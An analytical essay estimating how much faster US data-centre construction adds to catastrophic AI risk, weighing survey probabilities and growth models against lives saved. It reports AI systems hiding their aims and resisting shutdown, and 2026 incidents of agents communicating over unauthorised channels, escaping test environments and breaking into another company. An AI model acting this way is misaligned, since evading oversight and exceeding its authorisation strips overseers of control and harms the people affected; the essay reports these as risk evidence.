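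The growth rate of compute gives a rough estimate of how much sooner extra chips would let a developer start a training run. If compute doubles every five and a half months, a developer with 10% more of it can start a run of any given size about three weeks sooner. If compute grows only 2.5 times a year, the recent rate for sales of AI chips, the same 10% brings the start forward by more than five weeks. American policy probably couldn't add even 10%, because quicker permits don't produce electrical transformers or memory chips. A month is therefore a reasonable and perhaps generous guess at how much sooner a given training run could start if data centres were built faster.

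Extra chips would matter more if AI took over AI research. Most researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI first to speed up programming, then to handle parts of projects, and finally to run whole cycles of research. In the early stages, human oversight would limit the pace, so more chips would help only a little. In the last stage, a company could use more chips to run more AI researchers.

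Opinions differ on how close that stage is. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to control them. Some experimental systems can already change their own code, including in ways that make them better at changing it, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that such results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration.

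### Less time for safety research and law

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could substantially reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Current models provide much more evidence about how AI fails. If he is right, safety researchers can learn more from a month now than from a month in 2023.

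Acceleration may not take that month away from researchers, though. If every generation of models arrives a month early, researchers have just as long to study each one before the next appears. They do lose calendar time, which matters more for law. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026), an increase of about one percentage point a month. So a dangerous model that arrived a month early in that period would be about one percentage point more likely to be released before any such restriction. Most of those releases would not end in catastrophe, and a restriction might not prevent one.

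Forecasters on the panel disagreed about the size of the danger, but optimists and pessimists agreed in their written comments that faster progress increases it, because policy and society have less time to adapt. Their comments are the best evidence that building faster adds some risk, but they don't show how much.

### How a catastrophe might happen

People like Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) explains that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and resist being shut down, since it can't finish its task if it's switched off. A system could do both without malice, and one that understood its operators well enough might hide its aims until they could no longer stop it.

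How it would then kill billions of people is less clear. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that it could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and that drug design would be easy if such processes usually worked. This is a good reason to doubt that any one attempt would succeed, but it is less reassuring about a system that could make many attempts or was better at microbiology than he is. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects more broadly that nobody can prove or disprove the predictions. That is true of extinction itself, but people can test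 for some of the steps towards it, such as agents going beyond their instructions.

People could cause a catastrophe by misusing AI that remains under their control. A terrorist group could use a capable model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and larger data centres would make such models better and cheaper to run. In war, AI could speed up decisions to attack until nobody had time to correct a mistake. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might also strike first.

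Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A government or company with enough AI might not need them, so power could become concentrated. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies among today's ten biggest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected little change. A dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever remove it.

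More AI researchers worry about people misusing AI than about AI with badly set goals. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, about 70% thought that dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a similar share said the same of authoritarian control. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

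### What agents did in 2026

Until recently, the argument about loss of control relied on hypothetical systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used unauthorised channels to communicate with one another during tests of their hacking ability. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 700 of them broke into another AI company to solve a problem. Other developers' models have also escaped test environments and broken rules. TimesLIVE reported in September that there had been no major case of AI intentionally harming people.

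These incidents are weak evidence that AI will kill everyone. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, so breaking into things was close to what it had asked of them, and there is no evidence that they were trying to hurt anybody. But the incidents do support two steps in the argument: agents pursuing an assigned goal used methods that nobody had authorised, and one of the best-equipped developers in the world failed to contain them. Compute matters directly because a company needs a lot of chips to run hundreds of agents at once, and more capacity lets it run larger groups.

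Amodei has warned that, without sufficient safeguards, AI could within six to twelve months be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for a time, which some LEAP forecasters took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. Supporters of building faster can reply that small disasters and near misses make large ones less likely by frightening companies and governments into acting, as some LEAP forecasters expected.

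### What people mean by 10%

The most quoted probabilities of catastrophe come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In December 2024 it was 10%, though AI Impacts didn't publish that result until September 2026.

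Several well-known researchers gave similar figures in 2026, but for extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

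| Who answered | When | What event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | The same | Median 10% |
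| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | About 10% |
| Nanda | 2026 | Extinction, no date reported | At least 10% |

The 10% estimates refer to different outcomes and time periods. Hubinger's 10% is far more alarming than the researchers' 10%, which has no time limit and includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. LEAP's definition of a catastrophe includes events that nine-tenths of humanity could survive. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses an even looser definition, under which $100 billion of damage is enough to count as catastrophic. Its experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030.

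The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of recipients replied. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and AI Impacts thinks employees of frontier companies were under-represented. Individual answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, organisers asked the audience a very similar question, and the average answer was 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an estimate of 10% from 241 language models. These models learned from human writing, so their agreement with human experts provides almost no additional evidence.

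Some of those who are most worried don't give a number. Nate Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, said he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). These are informed opinions, but there are no past cases to check them against. They are a good reason not to put the total risk at zero, but they don't show how much building faster would add to it.

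### Slow and rapid progress compared

The LEAP figures come closest to an estimate of marginal risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about two speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
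|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

Eight percentage points is a large difference, but data-centre policy could cause only a small part of it. The scenarios differ by years of progress, whereas building faster might bring capabilities forward by a month. If building faster raised the chance of the rapid scenario by one percentage point, it would add 0.08 percentage points of risk by 2100, or about one chance in 1,250. This estimate also assumes that speed itself causes the whole eight-point difference. Progress might instead be rapid because powerful AI turns out to be easy to build, which slower construction would not change.

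AI researchers are about evenly divided over speed. AI Impacts asked them which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Choosing a faster pace doesn't necessarily mean thinking it is safe. Some researchers may accept more risk for the sake of the benefits, so a person can estimate a high total risk and still not favour slowing down.

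### The site and what runs on it

The catastrophic risk of a data centre comes from the models that people train and run there. Using a site to analyse mammograms and run existing chatbots adds very little risk, but using it to train a model that can improve itself might add a lot.

Most of the capacity outside the frontier companies goes to fairly harmless uses, which supports the case for building faster. But chips are easy to reassign. An owner can lease a site for video generation one year and for frontier training the next, and planning permits don't record which. OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's capacity is also growing. Running finished models can cause harm too, as the July incident showed.

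The risk from a new site is the average risk of its probable uses over its lifetime. A policy that speeds up every large site, as the 2025 executive order does, brings forward both the harmless uses and the dangerous ones.

### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed case that the danger is small at any speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building applications and from adopting them, each of which happens at its own pace. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt new tools slowly because they need evidence, training and new rules, and this gives people time to notice problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and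 that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, says that about a year after companies released models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them daily. The history of AI in breast screening, where the evidence took years to collect, is also consistent with slow adoption.

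In reply, *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way. The incidents of 2026 also suggest that slow adoption doesn't prevent harm done before customers start using a system. It protects a hospital from a bad diagnostic tool, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company from inside OpenAI, before any customer had adopted them. If AI automates AI research first, its most dangerous use will also be the one with the fewest outside institutions to slow it down.

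This argument also weakens the case for acceleration. If adoption takes decades however capable the chips are, building data centres faster brings few benefits forward, which makes premise 2 harder to defend. The argument supports leaving the pace alone more than it supports subsidies.

### If algorithms matter more than chips

Progress may come mainly from better ideas. A more efficient training method can replace thousands of chips, and refusing permits for data centres would not stop researchers from finding one. If ideas matter most, faster construction brings dangerous capabilities forward by less than the one-month figure. For example, if algorithms become three times as efficient every year and compute doubles every five and a half months, 10% more compute brings a given capability forward by about two weeks, compared with three if algorithms did not improve.

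But researchers find out which algorithmic ideas work by testing them, and these experiments take up most of the frontier developers' research compute. Extra capacity therefore speeds up algorithmic progress too, and would do so more if AI agents were proposing the ideas. A shortage of chips can also speed it up, by giving companies more reason to look for efficient methods. On balance, algorithmic progress is a good reason to lower the estimate, but not to set it at zero.

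A related worry is that restraint now would cause a more sudden jump in AI capabilities later. If developers stopped training while factories kept making chips, whoever resumed training would have years of unused hardware and could advance several stages at once, leaving safety researchers no chance to study the models in between. This is a serious objection to pausing training alone, but a weak argument for building data centres faster, because faster building adds to the stock of chips that could be used for such a jump.

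A supporter of faster building can repair the argument by supposing that chips pile up in warehouses for lack of power, or that algorithms keep improving until a burst of construction lets everyone apply them on a huge scale. Both could happen, but they are reasons to build steadily rather than stop and start, and building at the ordinary pace is about as steady as building faster.

### If China builds instead

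Many supporters accept that AI is dangerous and want the United States to build faster for that reason. They argue that if it holds back, China will build the capacity instead, and the first superintelligent system will belong to a government with less respect for individual rights and perhaps less concern for safety. The LessWrong essay takes this view, since it rejects the idea that AI is normal and concludes that the West must keep control of AI's direction. A long lead could also improve safety by leaving time for testing. A country two years ahead could take a year to test its systems, but it would not risk that delay if it were only two weeks ahead.

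If the United States builds fewer data centres, the effect on risk depends on how much of that capacity moves abroad and how much more dangerous it is there. If China built a third of what the United States gave up, and each chip there was one and a half times as dangerous, American restraint would still remove half of the risk that the American capacity would have added. At that level of danger, two-thirds of the capacity would have to move to China to cancel the benefit entirely. That seems unlikely in the near term as long as China has trouble getting enough advanced chips. Capacity could move more easily to allied countries with spare electricity, but then the fear of Chinese control would not apply.

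The argument also leaves out how China might respond to acceleration. A government that sees its rival subsidising data centres and opening federal land to them has more reason to do the same. If China did so, American data centres would add to Chinese ones instead of replacing them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described this pressure when they wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. The argument is strongest against an American halt and weaker against continuing at the ordinary pace, because the United States would still be building enormous amounts of capacity.

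### Aschenbrenner and Trammell's case for speed

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster technological progress can lower total risk even when new technology is dangerous. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the industry because he runs Situational Awareness, an investment fund that backs AI companies, but the argument is mathematical, so readers can check it for themselves.

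*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, depends only on how advanced technology is. The probability of surviving for ever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, X is infinite, and a catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology advances. If it does eventually fall towards zero, faster progress means fewer years at each dangerous level of technology, which reduces X and raises the chance of survival.

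Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.5% a year. If the stage lasts 20 years, X is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. At twice the speed, it lasts ten years and the chance falls to 4.9%. *AI acceleration*, a popular version of the argument from Faster, Please!, makes the same point about getting through ten steps of AI development in five years instead of 20.

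Wealth strengthens the effect. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the income. As it grows richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The hazard therefore rises and later falls with income, as some kinds of pollution have, in a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. With faster growth, countries reach the safer part of the curve sooner.

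The result depends on the assumption that danger comes from living with a technology. With AI, much of the danger may come from developing it, because each new model is an experiment that might go wrong. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), the total hazard is proportional to speed raised to ζ − 1. If doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard, ζ is 1 and the total stays the same, because the dangerous period lasts half as long. If doubling the speed triples the yearly hazard, the total rises by half, and the 9.5% chance of catastrophe in the example becomes 13.9%. People who say that safety research can't keep up are in effect claiming that ζ is greater than 1.

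Faster development is easier to defend when governments choose good safety policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk of catastrophe whenever ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1). ζ measures how steeply the yearly hazard rises with speed, β measures how strongly restraint reduces the hazard, and γ, which is above 1 here, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With common estimates of γ, the limit is above 2, so acceleration would still help even if doubling the speed quadrupled the yearly hazard. But this result assumes that governments choose the best policy and that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. A system for detecting new viruses in sewage can do this, but protective equipment has to be provided in each laboratory.

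The model also applies to progress across all technologies together, whereas data centres speed up AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this difficulty. In one of their examples, speeding up dangerous technology while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule makes long-term survival impossible when it would otherwise have been possible. If data centres bring capable agents forward by a month without speeding up alignment research and legislation, that example fits better than the main model. Supporters can answer that AI also speeds up vaccines, monitoring and safety research, which is partly true.

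Rivalry can also keep the hazard high in a rich world. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft, pointed out that fear of being conquered drives countries to build dangerous weapons however wealthy they are. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that the Kuznets curve depends on someone noticing the danger and changing course, which might never happen if an AI system was in charge and its values had been fixed before anyone understood the risk.

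Trammell and Aschenbrenner state most of these limits themselves. They say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that the effect of speed is ambiguous when development is the source of the danger. In a newer version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it can't show that the ordinary pace of data-centre construction, already very fast, is below the safest rate.

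The experts in LEAP don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to reduce other dangers much. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, with AI accounting for 10 points and other causes for about 5. If progress is slow, experts attribute about 30% of the total to AI, which implies a total near 7% and again leaves about 5 points for other causes. This comparison is rough because it relies on subtracting medians.

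### The range each side can defend

The table uses these pieces to give rough estimates of marginal risk. It assumes that an extra year of preparation would remove a tenth of the total risk a person sees in AI. That fraction is a guess, and someone who thinks a year would make no difference can enter zero. The first row instead assumes that AI adds no danger and ends all other dangers, whose combined 5% risk is spread over the 74 years to 2100.

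| View | Total AI risk | How much sooner | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only removes other dangers | 0% | 1 month | −0.006 points |
| AI is a normal technology | 0.1% | 1 month | +0.0008 points |
| Typical survey answer | 10% | 1 month | +0.08 points |
| Strong critic | 40% | 3 months | +1 point |

The critic's three months would require 25% to 45% more compute, or AI agents that do much of the research and so increase the effect of each chip. A supporter who expected half of the added risk to move to China anyway would halve the positive figures.

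A supporter can therefore defend a marginal risk between slightly below zero and about one in 100,000, and a critic can defend one in 100. The supporter's figure is right only if AI is almost harmless or the speed of building has almost no effect on the danger, and the incidents of 2026 and the LEAP forecasts make both hard to accept with confidence. The critic's figure is right only if American policy adds far more compute than equipment shortages seem likely to allow. A risk between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 is easier to defend than either, though it depends heavily on the guess about how much a year of preparation is worth. Whether any of these risks is too high depends on the break-even probability, at which the expected loss equals the benefit.

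## Weighing lives saved against a small chance of catastrophe

Premise 4 is that the benefits of building data centres faster outweigh the added risk. The simplest test is to compare deaths on both sides and work out how much added risk would cancel out the lives saved. The answer depends heavily on which benefits a supporter counts.

### The break-even rule

Let B be the number of lives that acceleration saves, L the number that a catastrophe would take, and p the marginal risk. Acceleration then adds pL expected deaths, so it passes the test if B is greater than pL. This means that p must be below the break-even probability, B/L.

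A value of 10,000 lives for B is generous for the medical benefits discussed so far. The earlier figures for building a year faster were at most about 110 deaths prevented through American breast screening and, in an invented example, 8,300 through new drugs.

| Lives saved by acceleration | Lives lost in the catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.2 billion (everyone) | 1 in 820,000 |
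| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 60 million | 8.2 billion | about 0.7%, or 1 in 137 |

Saving 10,000 lives justifies very little risk of extinction. Even the added risk of one in 100,000 that a supporter can defend amounts to 82,000 expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people, about eight times the number of lives saved.

The case for acceleration is much easier to defend if the catastrophe would kill 100 million people rather than more, though even that would be far worse than any pandemic of the past century. A marginal risk of one in 100,000 would then mean 1,000 expected deaths, well below the 10,000 lives saved. At one in 10,000, expected deaths would equal lives saved, and at one in 1,000 they would be ten times as high. The marginal risks that seem easiest to defend lie between these last two figures, so acceleration would at best break even.

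Catastrophes could kill different numbers of people, so the rule needs the average number of deaths. Suppose that nine-tenths of the marginal risk comes from events that kill 100 million people and one-tenth from extinction. The average is then 910 million deaths, and the break-even probability is 1 in 91,000. Extinction contributes 820 million of those deaths, so even a fairly small share of extinction risk largely determines the result.

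Counting years of life instead of lives makes faster building harder to justify. Screening mostly helps people in middle and old age, while a catastrophe would also kill children. If each of the 10,000 people saved gained ten years and each victim of extinction lost 40, the break-even probability would fall to about 1 in 3.3 million.

Munitions could increase B by deterring war. If faster building lowered the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people by one in 10,000, it would save another 10,000 expected lives and double the break-even probability. But counting this benefit means multiplying a small probability by a huge loss, as the critics do with AI.

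### If AI could prevent nearly all deaths

The third row of the table is based on a different argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If an advanced AI could prevent nearly all of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing, having it a year sooner would save about 60 million people. The break-even probability would be 6,000 times as high as in the first row.

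Scans and munitions contribute almost nothing to the argument from the third row, because the 10,000 lives in the first row are only one six-thousandth of its benefit. That benefit comes entirely from the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology can't use this argument, because a normal technology would not end ageing.

The 0.7% figure also assumes a full year's acceleration. If faster building brings the AI forward by only a month, it saves about 5 million people and the break-even probability is 0.06%. The typical survey answer of 10% total risk implied a marginal risk of 0.08 percentage points for a month, slightly above break-even, so acceleration would not be justified on this measure.

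The number of months doesn't matter, because it changes the benefit and the risk in proportion. If a year of preparation removes a tenth of the total risk, the two balance when that tenth equals 0.73%. Someone who puts the total risk from AI below about 7% should then favour speed, and someone who puts it higher should favour waiting. The benefit and the risk are much more evenly matched here than in the mammogram comparison.

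The comparison is close only if the AI can prevent nearly all deaths. If there is a one-in-five chance that it can, the dividing line falls from 7% to about 1.5%. Slow clinical trials don't necessarily remove the benefit of speed. If cures always arrived ten years after the AI, getting the AI a month earlier would still bring them a month earlier. But speed would gain little if laboratory work and trials set the pace regardless of when the AI arrives.

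### If building faster lowers the risk

Acceleration may lower the risk of catastrophe, as it could in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model. It would then save lives in expectation even without any other benefit. In the most favourable estimate from the previous section, a month's acceleration lowers the risk by 0.006 percentage points. That would save about 490,000 expected lives, nearly 50 times the figure for scans and drugs. Supporters who believe this estimate should base their case on the reduction in risk.

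People who are unsure whether building data centres faster raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe have to average the possibilities, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose someone thinks that building faster either raises the risk by 0.08 percentage points or lowers it by 0.006. Because the possible rise is so much larger, building faster lowers the risk on average only if the person is at least 93% confident in the fall.

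### Putting a price on small risks of death

Counting only deaths leaves out AI's other benefits, such as cheaper goods and less tedious work. Economists compare these with deaths by putting a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, a sum called the value of a statistical life.

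The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. European agencies more often ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death.

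If both sides of the comparison contain only deaths, the price put on each life cancels out and the rule is unchanged. For other benefits, the break-even probability is their value in money divided by the value of all the lives at stake. For example, the survey that Cartier reported valued AI tools at $172 billion a year to American users. At $11.8 million each, 330 million American lives are worth about $3.9 quadrillion. If faster building gave Americans an extra year of those tools, the break-even probability for a catastrophe that killed them all would be about 1 in 23,000.

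This measure works reasonably well for the added risk to each person, because a marginal risk below 0.1% is about the size of the job risks that economists study. It works badly for the catastrophe itself. Someone who would pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death does not have $11.8 million to avoid certain death, and might not accept certain death for any sum. Wage studies also cover workers who may die while their families and countries carry on, so they don't measure how much worse it would be if everyone died together.

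The value also rises with income, so a life in a poor country would count for less than one in a rich country. An American agency could avoid this by using one figure for everybody, but agencies mostly count effects on Americans, who are 4% of the people an extinction would kill. The value can also depend on the cause of death. Shulman and Thornley note that American and British authorities have recommended a higher figure for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die. That would favour screening, though Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to famine after a nuclear war and to engineered pandemics.

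### What governments should pay to reduce the risk

Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

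Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people in that period, so each American's chance of dying in a catastrophe that kills 5 billion is at least five in nine. The programme therefore reduces each American's risk of dying by about 0.055 percentage points and saves an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

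These figures are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to people already alive, so the case does not depend on caring about future generations.

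On the cautious figures, each additional 0.01 points of risk over the decade costs Americans about $65 billion. To justify building data centres faster, a policy's benefits, minus the cost of any subsidies, would have to exceed that amount for every 0.01 points of risk it adds.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible for a programme on this scale, but nobody can check it. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so their result gives little evidence of how much anyone can reduce the risk from AI in particular.

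Charles Jones, a Stanford University economist who studies growth, considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual US output per person.

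How much a country should spend on AI safety depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade, and safety spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output on safety would remove half of the removable part. The best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the average best amount was 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it.

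The main criticism is that nobody knows how effective safety spending would be. Jones assumed a wide range of values without measuring them, and it is hard to see how safety researchers could usefully spend even 1% of American output next year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give an exact figure. The model also takes the arrival of AI as given, so it can't be used to compare safety spending with building more slowly.

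Jones's price for risk doesn't depend on how well the spending works. At $10 million a life, a marginal risk of 0.08 percentage points costs each American $8,000, or about $2.6 trillion in total. Cheaper scans and faster shell production are worth far less than that. If the marginal risk is instead one in 100,000, the cost is only $100 per person, which the wider economic benefits of AI might well exceed.

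### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is a loss to anybody. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, a world with more good lives is better, even though people who are never born can't miss the lives they would have had.

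Counting future lives can greatly lower the break-even probability. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent 100 billion future lives as well as end 8.2 billion present ones. The break-even probability for 10,000 lives saved falls to about 1 in 11 million. If AI prevents nearly all deaths, the break-even probability for a year's acceleration falls from 0.73% to 0.055%. A longer future would lower both figures further.

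Counting future people makes little difference if humanity would recover from the catastrophe. It strengthens the case for speed if building faster makes survival more likely, because the fall in risk then saves a large number of future lives in expectation.

Few voters would accept the consequences of giving future lives their full weight. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government that did so would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minute reductions in existential risk. It might have to slow down every technology that carried a tiny risk of extinction, and so deny people cures for their diseases. They argue that democratic governments should instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add whatever voters are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. Voters could be willing to pay more than Shulman and Thornley assume, because a person may think it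 especially terrible for one generation to bring humanity to an end, even without valuing each unborn person as much as a living one.

Counting just one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of safety spending in Jones's main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forum post, finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk, because waiting uses up part of their own lives.

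### Jones on growth and extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when the wealth that AI might create would justify a chance of extinction. The paper's answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility, utility being a measure of how good someone's life is.

In the first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, or six times annual consumption. Running the AI for one more year therefore adds 10% of a year's consumption, against an expected loss worth 6%, so society should continue. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, the ratio of 10%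 to 1%.

How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature, which Jones measures with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

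The results differ because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and present consumption set to 1, Jones's formula for utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Utility today is therefore 6. Doubling consumption would raise it to 6.5, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Greater wealth can therefore increase utility by no more than a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero.

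The logarithmic result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below 6, so society should not start at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

In his second model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people adopt it. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

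| Curvature (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption only | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make a great difference in the model because their value doesn't level off as the value of extra wealth does. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the second century is worth about as much as the first. Jones describes this gain as being in the same units as the risk of extinction. Medical benefits are therefore the most likely to justify a large gamble, but they would have to be far greater than those of better screening.

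When Jones gives future generations more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and, in the model, there would be more of them as fewer people die. This result depends on a permanent fall in mortality that people could never achieve without taking the risk, which is a strong assumption about the next thousand years of medicine.

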